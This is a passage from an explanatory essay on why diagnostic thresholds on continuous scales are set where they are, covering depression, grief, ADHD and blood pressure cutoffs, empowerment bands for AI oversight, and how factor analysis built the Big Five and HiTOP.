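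The move from step 3 to step 4 shifts the meaning of "arbitrary" from "not fixed by nature" to "chosen without a good reason". A speed limit of 50 km/h is arbitrary only in the first sense. Deaths rise and journey times fall smoothly as speed increases, but a town council can weigh the two to justify choosing 50 over 90, though it would struggle to justify 50 over 49. People can usually narrow a threshold to a range by looking at its consequences, then pick a round number within that range for convenience. Toffalini and colleagues similarly distinguish the practical value of a diagnosis from any claim that the condition has a natural boundary.

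A threshold on a continuous scale can therefore be justified, but only if somebody has looked at what happens on either side of it.

### Five symptoms of depression

A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five symptoms from a list of nine. In *Dr. Robert Spitzer*, a tribute published by MDedge, the psychiatrist Daniel Carlat recalls asking Spitzer in 2007 where the number five came from. Spitzer said that his committee had asked clinicians and researchers how many symptoms a patient ought to have, and had settled by consensus on an arbitrary number. When Carlat asked why it wasn't four or six, Spitzer replied, "Because four just seemed like not enough. And six seemed like too much." He added that even the field trials had revealed no sharp dividing line.

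This guess may have been reasonable. Experienced clinicians may have had a sense of how much harm comes from labelling ordinary unhappiness as a disorder and how much from missing an ill patient. But Spitzer's account does not explicitly compare the two harms, so readers cannot check the reasoning.

Kendler and Gardner (1998), in *Boundaries of Major Depression*, tested whether risk jumps at five symptoms. They interviewed female twins in Virginia up to three times over about five years and checked whether the number of symptoms a woman reported predicted her own later episodes and her twin sister's risk of depression. Risk did not rise much more between four and five symptoms than between three and four, as it should have if five marked a real boundary. Women with only three or four symptoms had a significantly higher risk than women without a depressive syndrome, and a straight line fitted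 both relationships about as well as any model with a break. The risk of later episodes looked higher from seven symptoms upwards, but adding a bend there did not significantly improve the fit.

The DSM's two-week minimum duration did not mark a boundary either. Women whose episodes had lasted 5 to 13 days were, if anything, slightly more likely to have another episode than women whose episodes had lasted two to eight weeks. Kendler and Gardner found one break, between moderate and severe impairment, but the DSM draws its line elsewhere, and the break did not appear in the twin sisters' risk. The sample included only white women, and the researchers tested the criteria one at a time, so they could have missed a boundary defined by a combination of criteria.

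### Twelve months of grief

The American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder to the DSM in 2022. An adult can receive the diagnosis only if the death happened at least 12 months earlier, whereas ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, requires at least six months. According to Holly Prigerson, whose research helped to establish the diagnosis, two research teams believed they could identify the disorder at six months, but the association "begged and pleaded" for a 12-month minimum because it feared a public backlash (The Japan Times, 2022, from the New York Times).

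*A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM*, an article in the newsletter Psychiatry at the Margins, compares her version with a 2023 history by Zachar, First and Kendler, which doesn't mention any pleading. In that history, an expert panel kept a 12-month rule already in DSM-5, partly because of evidence that clinicians disliked the six-month one. The newsletter's author doesn't know which version is right.

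In Prigerson's account, consequences for the association's public standing influenced the choice of 12 months. The choice could also be defended by its consequences for patients. Her research found that grief symptoms peak within six months for most people, so some of those in severe distress at six months will recover without help, and a later line should produce fewer false alarms. But people who won't recover without help must wait another six months for treatment, even though a psychotherapy designed for prolonged grief did better in trials than antidepressants. Neither account of the 12-month rule mentions anyone comparing the harm from false alarms with the harm from delayed treatment.

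The rule only prevents a diagnosis before one year. After that, the patient must still have severe symptoms that impair daily life and go beyond what their culture expects. Critics sometimes misread the rule to mean that grief becomes an illness after a year.

The details of such rules change who gets a diagnosis. Treml, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, applied both manuals to 1,062 bereaved people in Germany. The DSM criteria identified 50 people (4.7%) and the ICD-11 criteria 57 (5.4%), but only 41 people met both, and another 25 met only one. The manuals disagreed partly because of duration and partly because the ICD-11 criteria require one accompanying symptom and the DSM criteria three. The ICD-11 figure rose to 6.8% when the researchers counted the six months from the death instead of asking how long the grief itself had lasted.

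### Symptom counts in ADHD

An ADHD diagnosis under DSM-5 requires six symptoms of inattention or six of hyperactivity and impulsivity in children, and five of either from the age of 17. The adult threshold was also six until 2013, according to American Scientist's *Rethinking Adult ADHD*. *Breaking down the attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder construct to build a valid diagnosis* cites research in which people selected by a count of five symptoms were not significantly less impaired than those selected by a count of six.

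Arildskov and colleagues, in *How much impairment is required for ADHD?* (2021), tested whether impairment jumps at some level of symptom severity. Parents of about 2,000 children in the first three school grades rated their child's symptoms and impairment in daily life. The children came from the general population, so the sample had no gap in the middle of the scale. Impairment rose in a straight line as symptoms became more severe. The result held after the researchers adjusted for sex, family circumstances, and conduct and emotional problems. Errors in the ratings would blur a sharp step into a slope, but a large step should still have made part of the line steeper than the rest.

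When impairment rises in a straight line with the number of symptoms, there is no obvious place to set a diagnostic cutoff. *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced* (Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger, 2022) gives the example of oppositional defiant disorder, a childhood pattern of anger and defiance. The DSM-IV team plotted the number of symptoms against impairment and found a straight line. It then chose an arbitrary level of impairment and used the plot to find the corresponding number of symptoms. Lahey, who was on the team, says the experience was a turning point in his rejection of diagnostic categories.

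His objection is fair, but the exercise still had some value. Parents, clinicians and insurers can sensibly argue about how impaired a child should be before a clinic steps in. It is much harder for them to argue about whether to require four symptoms or five without knowing what the symptoms lead to.

The best symptom cutoff also depends on whom researchers test. In *ADHD in DSM-5*, a field trial with 18- and 19-year-olds, a cutoff of four inattention symptoms best predicted moderate to severe impairment when the analysis included people with no symptoms on the screening questionnaire. Among those who had screened positive, the best cutoff was five. For hyperactivity and impulsivity, it rose from one to four. *Sex Bias in the Clinical Diagnosis of ADHD* argues that girls can be as impaired as boys with fewer than six symptoms, so a single cutoff may miss more girls.

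### The comparison with blood pressure

Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) argues that the cut-offs for high blood pressure are chosen to manage cardiovascular risk, while the DSM's thresholds do not clearly optimise anything. Blood pressure is a useful comparison because it has no natural break either. 新京报's *国际指南更新 高血压被重新定义* (2026), a Beijing newspaper report, quotes a neurologist who says heart disease and stroke increase by 50% for every 10 points of systolic pressure (when the heart beats) and 5 points of diastolic pressure (between beats) above 115/75. At that rate, each extra point of systolic pressure, with diastolic pressure rising in step, adds about 4% to the risk.

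朱 and 林 (2026), in *高血压的标准改了？*, a newspaper article from Zhejiang province, ask why a person with a blood pressure of 139/89 counts as healthy and one at 140/90 as ill. Ding Fang, a hypertension specialist, answers that the risk does not suddenly appear at 140/90. Doctors chose that line after weighing several considerations, to make treatment and public health easier to manage.

In medicine, though, researchers can treat patients to different blood pressure targets and compare how many have strokes. 中国宁波网's *新版国际高血压指南发布！在这一区间的人，要尽早干预* (2026), a Chinese news summary, describes a 2025 study of patients at high cardiovascular risk. Lowering systolic pressure to below 120 rather than below 140 halved the risk of a brain bleed and did not raise the risk of strokes caused by blocked vessels. The summary also cites a 2020 estimate that keeping systolic pressure below 120 adds six months to three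 years to the lives of people with hypertension.

The lines have moved over time. American guidelines lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 in 2017 and kept it there in 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that research since 2017 has strengthened the case for lower targets. In October 2026 the International Society of Hypertension kept 140/90 as its definition but renamed the range just below it from "high-normal" to "elevated". Ding Fang sees patients at 136/88 who hear that they don't have hypertension yet, feel relieved and put the report in a drawer for a year.

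| Blood pressure | International guideline, 2026 | American guideline, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 130/80 | Normal | Not hypertension |
| 130–139/80–89 | Elevated | Stage 1 hypertension |
| 140–159/90–99 | Grade 1 hypertension | Stage 2 hypertension |
| 160/100 or more | Grade 2 hypertension | Stage 2 hypertension |

A person at 135/85 therefore has hypertension by the American definition but not by the international one, although both bodies have access to the same trials. Those trials mostly compare treatment targets. They can show that lower pressure is better for the patients who took part, but someone still has to decide at what reading to start treatment and what to call that reading.

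The guidelines differ less in treatment than in labels, since both now aim for less than 130/80 in most adults. The international guideline sets a basic target of below 140/90 and a stricter one of below 130/80, and reserves "optimal" care for places with the resources (International Society of Hypertension, *ISH publishes new global hypertension practice guidelines*, 2026). The American guideline also uses a second quantity, the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. According to JUCM, adults without the disease whose risk is below 7.5% first try three to six months of lifestyle changes, and start drugs only if their pressure stays at 130/80 or above.

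### What a cut costs

Even a well-chosen cut throws information away, because everyone on the same side of it gets the same label. The loss is easy to calculate for a bell-shaped scale. If the scores correlate at *r* with some outcome, a yes-or-no label made from them correlates at only

*r* × φ(*z*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *z* is the position of the cut in standard deviations from the mean, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and *p* is the share of people above the cut. This follows from the MAMBAC formula for the difference between the average outcomes on the two sides of a cut. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of the outcome, and multiplying by the standard deviation of the label, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), turns it into a correlation.

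For a cut at the median, φ(0) is 0.399 and √(0.5 × 0.5) is 0.5, so the label keeps 80% of the correlation. The table starts from a correlation of 0.50. The last column shows roughly how many more people a study would need to detect the weaker relationship equally well.

| Share of people above the cut | Correlation that remains | Sample needed, compared with the full scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 1.6 times |
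| 25% | 0.37 | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 0.29 | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 0.24 | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 0.13 | 14 times |

A cutoff loses the most information when the category is rare. A cutoff at the top 1%, for example, groups a person who narrowly missed it with the healthiest person in the sample.

Real data show losses of a similar size. *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology* (Markon et al., 2011) combined 58 studies with 59,575 participants. It estimated that using a continuous measure instead of a discrete one raises reliability by 15% and validity (how well the measure relates to other things it should relate to) by 37%. It found little evidence of exceptions for any disorder or type of sample. The 37% gain is almost exactly what the formula gives for a cut with a quarter of people above it, but the studies used many different measures, so the match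 may be a coincidence. Because the required sample shrinks with the square of the correlation, a researcher who keeps the full scale needs only a little over half as many participants.

These losses depend on the outcome rising steadily with the score. The label would lose nothing if the outcome jumped exactly at the cut and was flat everywhere else. A finer scale is also not always better. *How continuous is continuous enough?* describes conflicting results on rating scales. In one set, reliability peaks at about six or seven response options and then declines, while in the other it keeps rising slowly. The evidence is therefore strongest against having only two categories, and a scale with six levels, like those of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, need not lose much.

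### Why cases near the line change sides

A cut also makes a measurement less stable. Lahey and colleagues describe 288 children whose parents rated nine symptoms of depression twice, 7 to 14 days apart. The total ratings agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers reduced each rating to whether the symptom was present or absent, the correlation fell to 0.74. When they reduced the symptoms to a diagnosis, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.44. Lahey and colleagues note that kappa and the intraclass correlation are not directly comparable. Only 34.6% of the children who met the criteria for depression the first time still met them the second time.

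The children's depression may not have changed much in that time. Every score contains some error, and with a reliability of 0.83 the typical error is √(1 − 0.83), or about 0.41 standard deviations. Someone whose true level is exactly on the line is equally likely to score on either side, so two tests will give different results half the time. If the true level is 0.41 standard deviations from the line, the results will differ about 27% of the time, and at twice that distance about 4%.

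These borderline cases make up a larger share of the people who meet a rare diagnosis, because a bell curve falls so steeply that most people past the cut are only just past it. If the cut is set at the top tenth, more than half of the people above it score within 0.41 standard deviations of it.

Random error does not fully explain the changes in this sample, however. The published percentages and kappa are consistent with 26 children having the diagnosis at the first rating and 12 at the second, with 17 losing it and 3 gaining it. Random error alone should have moved roughly equal numbers across a fixed line in each direction. The parents probably reported somewhat fewer or milder symptoms overall the second time, which was enough to put most of the diagnosed children below the cutoff.

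### Weighing false alarms against misses

Decision theory offers a way to choose a cut by its consequences. Suppose a case has probability *P* of leading to harm unless someone acts. Acting is a false alarm if no harm was coming, and costs *C*<sub>FP</sub>. Failing to act is a miss if harm follows, and costs *C*<sub>FN</sub>. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *P*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>, and the expected cost of not acting is *P* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Acting is cheaper whenever

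*P* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the line is at a probability of 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the line is at 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and it makes sense to act even though nine out of ten borderline cases would have been fine without action.

The formula assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If acting prevents only half of it, the benefit of acting halves and the line rises from 0.1 to 1 / (1 + 4.5), or about 0.18. The formula also depends on realistic probabilities. A clinician who thinks a risk is 20% when it is 5% will act too often, even if the line is in the right place.

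The result is a cutoff in probability, and to turn it into a number of symptoms or a blood pressure reading, researchers need to know how likely harm is at each score. Kendler and Gardner came close to this for depression by estimating how the risk of later episodes rises with the number of symptoms. To defend a cutoff of five symptoms, someone would also have to judge how harmful it is to treat a person who would have stayed well, and how harmful it is to leave a person untreated who would have become ill. People will disagree about those harms, but they are at least something that matters to patients.

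The same scale may also need several lines. Doctors can advise eating less salt even when a patient's risk is low, because unnecessary advice does little harm, but a drug with side effects needs a higher threshold. Psychiatry at the Margins recommends that the next DSM state what evidence supports each threshold and whether a different clinical goal would change it.

A threshold chosen in this way is still arbitrary in the sense of step 3, because the trait has no break at that point. But anyone who objects to it now has to dispute a probability or a cost, not just point out that the trait is continuous.

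### The empowerment cut-offs for AI

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define their levels of efficacy mostly in words, but they suggest empowerment, a measure from a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues, as one way to measure how much influence a system has over its environment. Empowerment captures how far an agent's actions can affect what its own sensors later detect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it on a scale from 0 to 1. A system close to 0 only observes. Above that, a score below 0.33 means constrained impact, a score from 0.33 up to 0.67 means intermediate impact, and anything higher means comprehensive impact.

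Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no reason for the cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.67, which divide the scale into thirds. This is fairly harmless for summarising scores. If systems were spread evenly over the scale, three equal bands would keep about 94% of any linear correlation with an outcome, compared with 87% for a single cut in the middle. The unexplained cut-offs are a problem because the bands also help to set a system's efficacy level, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link to risk and to how much oversight the system should have.

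When an empowerment scale is divided into equal thirds, the higher thirds cover a wider range of influence. Empowerment is a channel capacity, which rises with the logarithm of the number of different outcomes an agent can reliably produce and then detect. A simple way to put it on a 0-to-1 scale is to divide by the largest possible value. In an invented environment with 64 possible states, an agent that can produce 4 of them scores log 4 / log 64, or about 0.33, and one that can produce 16 scores about 0.67. The intermediate band therefore runs from 4 outcomes to 16, and the comprehensive band from 16 to 64.

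The number of outcomes an agent can control is also a poor guide to the harm it could do. An agent that can switch each of six lamps on or off controls all 64 states of its environment and scores 1. An agent that can only open or close a floodgate, in an environment of the same size, controls two states and scores 0.17. Both work in the physical world, so the lamp controller gets the highest level on the efficacy grid, 5, and the floodgate controller gets a 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do say that a more precise assessment would have to examine the sector in which a system works.

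To support a particular cutoff, researchers would need to measure empowerment in many systems, follow them in one kind of work under the same supervision, and record how often they destroyed data, lost money or injured someone. Randomly assigning narrower or wider permissions to copies of one model would be the closest equivalent of a blood pressure trial. Serious incidents may be too rare for a small study to detect, so researchers might have to count near misses too. The invented figures below show how they could use the results.

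| Empowerment | Office assistants with a serious incident within a year | Payment systems with a serious incident within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 71% |

No single pair of cutoffs would suit both payment systems and office assistants. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, extra oversight becomes worthwhile at an empowerment score of 0.3 for payment systems and 0.7 for office assistants. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it becomes worthwhile at 0.7 for payment systems, and none of the office assistants in the table needs it.

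Unless the incident rate jumps at the line, two systems just either side of it are almost the same. In the physical world, a system at 0.32 has an efficacy level of 3, while systems at 0.34 and 0.66 both have a level of 4. On the invented payment figures, the systems at 0.32 and 0.34 would differ in risk by one to two percentage points, and those at 0.34 and 0.66 by more than twenty. A regulator who saw only the levels would wrongly conclude that the first pair differed more.

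Medicine has ways to reduce the problems that a cutoff creates. The international blood pressure guideline recommends at least two visits with three readings at each, and uses the average of the last two readings, so that one odd reading does not decide the diagnosis. Doctors also adjust treatment to the reading and the patient's other risks. A regulator could similarly test a borderline system several times, consider its score as well as its level, and increase the requirements gradually as the score rises. A gradual increase would also give developers less reason to lower a system's score from 0.34 to 0.32 by removing a trivial ability, which would avoid the stricter rules but leave the system just as dangerous.

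## How factor analysis finds dimensions and arranges them in a hierarchy

Doctors disagree about where hypertension starts, but they agree on blood pressure as the scale. Psychologists had to find their scales, and for nearly a century they have mostly used factor analysis to do it. They start with a table of correlations among many measures and estimate a smaller number of latent variables, called factors, that would account for those correlations. Both the Big Five and HiTOP came from this method, so how much to trust them depends partly on how it works.

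### From a table of correlations to a factor

Suppose a researcher gives a group of patients four short questionnaires and gets these correlations (the numbers are invented):

| | Low mood | Hopelessness | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 0.56 | | |
| Worry | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Insomnia | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

All four scores are correlated with one another, low mood most strongly. A single factor, which the researcher might name distress, may be related to all four. A measure's loading is a number indicating how strongly it is related to the factor. If one factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between any two measures is the product of their loadings.

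That is enough to work backwards. Call the loadings of low mood, hopelessness and worry *a*, *b* and *c*. Then *ab* = 0.56, *ac* = 0.48 and *bc* = 0.42. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels *b* and *c*:

*a*² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

So low mood has a loading of 0.8. Dividing its other correlations by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for hopelessness, 0.6 for worry and 0.5 for insomnia.

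The researcher has now used four of the six correlations and can test the idea on the other two. Hopelessness and insomnia should correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and worry and insomnia at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Both predictions match the table. If worry and insomnia had correlated at 0.50, perhaps because both questionnaires asked about lying awake worrying, one factor would not have been enough to explain the correlations.

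The square of a loading is the share of a measure's variation that the factor accounts for. This share is 64% for low mood and 25% for insomnia. The other 75% of the variation in insomnia scores comes from everything else that affects them, such as night shifts, noisy neighbours and careless answers.

The general model is

*x* = Λ*f* + ε.

Here *x* is the list of one person's scores, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and *f* is the list of that person's positions on the factors. Λ (lambda) is the table of loadings, with a row for each measure and a column for each factor. ε (epsilon) is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. In the example, someone one standard deviation above average on distress is expected to score half a standard deviation above average on insomnia.

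The model implies a complete table of correlations:

ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ.

Φ (phi) contains the correlations among the factors. Λᵀ is the table of loadings with its rows and columns swapped, so that the multiplication pairs every measure with every other. Ψ (psi) contains the unexplained variation in each measure. In the basic model, the unexplained parts are unrelated to one another. With one factor, Φ is 1, and the formula reduces to the products above.

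When a model has two factors, the correlation between them, given in Φ, also affects how measures correlate. If the factors correlate at 0.5, a measure that loads 0.8 on one and a measure that loads 0.7 on the other will correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. This is how a factor model represents comorbidity between disorders in different groups.

Real correlations never match a model exactly. Researchers use software to find the loadings whose implied correlations come closest to the observed ones, then judge the remaining gap with fit indices.

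### Choosing the number of factors

Adding factors always improves a model's fit to the data, so researchers need a rule for when to stop, and a common one is parallel analysis. The researcher first calculates eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each successive factor could account for. An eigenvalue of 1 equals the variation in a single measure. For the invented table above, the first eigenvalue is 2.27 and the second is 0.72.

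Pure noise also produces a first eigenvalue above 1, because chance correlations are rarely exactly zero. The researcher therefore generates random data with the same number of people and measures, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random data. With four measures and 200 people, random data give first and second eigenvalues that are both slightly above 1 on average. The first factor's eigenvalue is well above this level and the second's is below it, so the researcher keeps only the first factor.

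The rule can leave many factors. *Examining the role of personality functioning in a hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology* reports an analysis of 98 scales. Parallel analysis supported 14 components, and a second rule supported 14 or 15. (Components come from principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis but doesn't separate out measurement error.) Rules can disagree by more than that, and researchers then tend to favour the solution they can make sense of.

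### Rotation

Even after researchers choose how many factors to use, the data do not determine what those factors are. The table gives two sets of loadings for the same four invented measures. In each set, the two factors are uncorrelated.

| Measure | Factor A | Factor B | Factor C | Factor D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.80 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Hopelessness | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Anger | 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
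| Aggression | 0 | 0.60 | 0.42 | −0.42 |

In the first pair, people differ in how sad they are (A) and how angry they are (B). In the second, they differ in how upset they are in general (C) and in whether they are sad rather than angry (D). The two pairs describe people differently but imply identical correlations, so a bigger sample would not help to choose between them. Sadness and hopelessness correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in the first version and, after rounding, at 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 in the second. Sadness and anger correlate at zero in both.

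Moving from one version to the other is called rotation, because it turns the axes of a graph while the points stay where they are. Most analysts rotate towards "simple structure", in which each measure has a high loading on one factor and loadings near zero on the rest, because this makes the factors easier to name.

Haeffel, Jeronimus and colleagues (2022), in *Folk Classification and Factor Rotations*, a critique of HiTOP, object that this procedure allows an infinite number of well-fitting models, and that researchers often choose among them by ease of interpretation and personal preference. They are right about the mathematics, but a person's scores on A and B can be converted exactly into scores on C and D, so either pair predicts any outcome equally well when both scores are used. Rotation doesn't settle which single factors deserve a name and a theory, but outside evidence can help.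 For example, a drug that reduced anger without changing sadness would be a reason to prefer A and B.

### Trait words, the Big Five and HEXACO

Researchers also choose the measures. Personality psychologists took theirs from the dictionary, which was an unusually good source. According to the lexical hypothesis, people coin and keep using words for the differences between people that matter to them, so a language's trait words should cover the important traits.

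In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed about 18,000 English words for describing people, of which roughly 4,500 named stable traits. Working without a modern computer, Raymond Cattell cut these to 35 rating scales in the 1940s and reported about a dozen factors. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, working for the US Air Force, analysed ratings on Cattell's scales from several groups of people and found that only five factors recurred. Later researchers, notably Lewis Goldberg, found much the same five in larger sets of words chosen independently of Cattell's.

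The result still depends on which words are included. Allport and Odbert had put highly evaluative words, such as "evil", on a separate list, and most later studies left them out. When Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller included such words in the 1980s, they found seven factors.

The best-known rival to the Big Five is HEXACO, a six-factor model that Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee proposed in the early 2000s after comparing studies of trait words in seven languages. It adds a factor called honesty-humility, which runs from sincere, fair and modest people to sly, greedy and boastful ones. It also assigns some traits to different factors. Irritability, for example, is part of neuroticism in the Big Five but part of low agreeableness in HEXACO.

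That last change resembles a rotation, and correlations among trait words may never settle it. The sixth factor is easier to evaluate because researchers can test whether it adds information. They can check, for instance, whether an honesty score improves predictions of who will cheat when the five scores are already known. Researchers also choose the shape of the model. Haeffel and colleagues cite several studies in which personality descriptions fitted a three-dimensional sphere better than they fitted five factors.

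The Big Five factors have turned up repeatedly, in ratings by different people and from different word lists, and they predict outcomes outside the questionnaire. But five is the number researchers usually get when they start with ordinary trait words, remove the evaluative ones, and rotate the factors to simple structure, so it is too strong to say that there are five personality traits.

### How HiTOP stacks its factors

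Factors that correlate have a correlation table of their own, Φ, and nothing stops a researcher from factor-analysing that table too. Doing so gives broader factors, and repeating it gives a hierarchy. HiTOP has six main levels. Conway (2026), in *How does dimensional diagnosis change psychopathology research?*, uses sleep problems to explain them:

| Level | What it contains | Where a sleep problem appears |
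|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Single complaints and behaviours | Waking too early |
| Symptom components and maladaptive traits | Groups of very similar symptoms, and lasting tendencies | Insomnia |
| Syndromes | Components that tend to occur together | Vegetative depression, the bodily side of depression |
| Subfactors | Groups of related syndromes | Distress |
| Spectra | Broad domains | Internalizing |
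| Superspectra | The broadest dimensions | The general factor of psychopathology, or p |

The internalizing spectrum covers problems people mostly suffer inwardly, such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The other spectra are somatoform problems (distressing bodily symptoms), thought disorder, detachment (withdrawal from other people), disinhibited externalizing (impulsive behaviour and substance use) and antagonistic externalizing (hostility and callousness). The two externalizing spectra combine into a broader externalizing dimension.

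Conway considers every level of the hierarchy an equally valid description and thinks the choice of level should depend on the research question. A researcher who wants to know why people wake at four in the morning should recruit people with that symptom. A researcher who suspects that bad sleep is part of a wider tendency to negative emotion would do better to recruit people by their distress or internalizing scores.

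Individual symptoms are usually less strongly related to factors higher in the hierarchy. Suppose insomnia has a loading of 0.5 on distress, distress has a loading of 0.9 on internalizing, and internalizing has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor. If insomnia has no other connection to the general factor, its loading on that factor is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.32, and the general factor accounts for only about 10% of the variation in insomnia. A person with a high score on the general factor therefore probably has many problems, but it is hard to tell from the score which ones.

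Aftab points out in *Philosophical Considerations Around HiTOP* that symptoms and traits both occur at every level of the hierarchy, so the levels don't run from passing symptoms at the bottom to permanent traits at the top. Symptoms and traits differ in the length of time they describe. For example, "I slept badly this week" and "I have always slept badly" can measure the same dimension over different periods.

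### Does the structure hold up?

HiTOP's founders assembled the first version in 2017 by reading the factor-analytic studies and judging what the results had in common. Nobody had estimated the whole hierarchy from a single dataset. *Meta-analysis of structural evidence for the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) model* (Ringwald, Forbes and Wright, 2023) came closer by pooling correlations among 23 DSM diagnoses from 48 samples totaling 120,596 people.

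The analysis extracted one factor, then two, then three, and showed how each factor divided. The single factor split into internalizing and externalizing. Psychosis then separated from internalizing, and externalizing split into antagonism and disinhibition. The fifth factor was detachment. Nearly every diagnosis loaded mainly on the factor where HiTOP places it. One exception was avoidant personality disorder, which HiTOP lists under detachment but was more closely related to internalizing in this analysis.

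Ringwald and colleagues obtained their five-factor model by dropping bipolar disorder and dependent personality disorder. With all 23 diagnoses, the software could not find a solution with more than four factors, and the four-factor model fitted poorly. The five-factor model met one of the three conventional standards of fit they had adopted. Its comparative fit index was 0.92, where 1 is perfect and the standard was 0.95. Its root mean square error of approximation was 0.07, where 0 is perfect and the standard was 0.06. Both misses are small, and Ringwald and colleagues call the fit good, but another team could reasonably have called it borderline. The study also had too few diagnoses to test the subfactors.

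*The broad structure of psychopathology in the All of Us Research Program* (Ehteshami and Waldman, 2025) avoided the problem of pooling unlike studies by analyzing 39 diagnoses in the health records of 127,963 Americans. It compared several models specified in advance. The best had six correlated factors: fear, distress, externalizing, substance use, thought problems and neurodevelopmental disorders. This model held up in random halves of the sample and fitted better than models with diagnoses assigned to factors at random.

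This broadly resembles HiTOP, but HiTOP puts substance use inside an externalizing spectrum, while these data supported a separate factor. Ehteshami and Waldman could not tell from the usual fit indices whether fear and distress are two factors or one, so they used other criteria, such as how strong and consistent the loadings were. Everyone in the sample had at least one psychiatric diagnosis, which tends to lower the correlations, because anyone in it without depression must have something else. The factors may be more closely related in the general population.

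### Starting again from the symptoms

Both studies factor-analysed DSM diagnoses, which is an odd basis for a system meant to replace those diagnoses. Diagnoses that share symptoms, such as major depression and dysthymia, will correlate partly because the DSM's committees gave them overlapping criteria.

Forbes, Neo and colleagues (2023) measured how often symptoms repeat across diagnoses in *Elemental psychopathology*. They broke 202 adult diagnoses and subtypes into 1,419 symptoms and found that only 628 were distinct. Of these, 397 appeared in only one diagnosis each, and the other 231 accounted for 72% of the 1,419. Insomnia was the most repeated symptom, appearing in 22 diagnoses. Ten of the 15 most repeated symptoms belonged to major depression, so some of depression's very high comorbidity must come from overlap in the manual's symptom lists.

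One remedy is to ignore the diagnoses and ask people about symptoms one at a time. Miriam Forbes and another team did this in *Reconstructing Psychopathology*, published in May 2025. *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms*, a commentary on the study, describes how the team rewrote the symptoms in DSM-5 as 680 first-person statements and asked 14,762 people how true each had been of them in the past year. Everybody saw the statements in random order. Earlier questionnaires had often grouped questions by diagnosis, which might have encouraged people to give similar answers to questions in the same group.

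The researchers then grouped the symptoms with two clustering methods and kept only the groups on which both agreed. They built the higher levels in a similar way, and checked the results from 11,762 people against results from a separate 3,000. They ended up with 139 syndromes, 81 symptoms that belonged to no syndrome, 27 subfactors and eight spectra. They named the single dimension at the top the "Big Everything" so that nobody would mistake it for a discovered object.

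Major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder did not appear among the syndromes. Low mood and loss of pleasure formed one small group, while suicidal thoughts, guilt and self-criticism formed others. The manual's nine depressive symptoms did not form a single statistical group, though people still have them in varying combinations.

The sleep symptoms of depression also moved, but they stayed within the internalizing spectrum. HiTOP places insomnia under distress, which is part of internalizing. In the new hierarchy, internalizing has a separate subfactor for disturbed sleep and trauma, alongside distress, fear and social withdrawal.

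That is roughly what happened to HiTOP as a whole. The upper levels of the new model resemble the existing ones, and the largest additions are in areas that HiTOP had barely covered, such as dissociation and neurodevelopmental problems. In November 2025 the HiTOP consortium (2025) shared a post by a researcher who had argued for eight years that the system relied too heavily on DSM diagnoses. The researcher now reported that rebuilding it from the ground up "doesn't change much". This is reassuring about the spectra, but it is not fully independent evidence, because the 680 statements came from the DSM, and a form of suffering that the manual leaves out could not have appeared in the results. The survey also relied on self-report, so it could not distinguish insomnia caused by alcohol withdrawal from insomnia caused by anxiety.

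Other recent results are similar in general structure but differ in the details. Faulkenberry, Lee and colleagues, in *Validation of the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology-Self-Report (HiTOP-SR)*, initially found seven factors when they gave HiTOP's own questionnaire to 775 people. *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population*, from 2026, reports a 12-factor solution that lists detachment, a broad factor, alongside narrow ones such as compulsive checking and compulsive washing. An obsessive-compulsive questionnaire with several questions about washing can easily produce a washing factor, whether or not washing belongs at the same level as detachment.

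### Reliability and prediction

The usefulness of a replicable structure also depends on how precisely people's positions on it can be measured and what those positions predict. A 45-item HiTOP questionnaire is reasonably precise. *Validation of the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology Brief Report (HiTOP-BR)* reports reliabilities of 0.77 to 0.88 for its scales, where 1 would mean no measurement error, in a community sample of 1,049 German speakers and 601 people seeking psychotherapy. The expected six factors appeared in both groups, although some items were also related to factors they were not written for. Markon and colleagues measured the advantage that scales of this kind have over yes-or-no labels.

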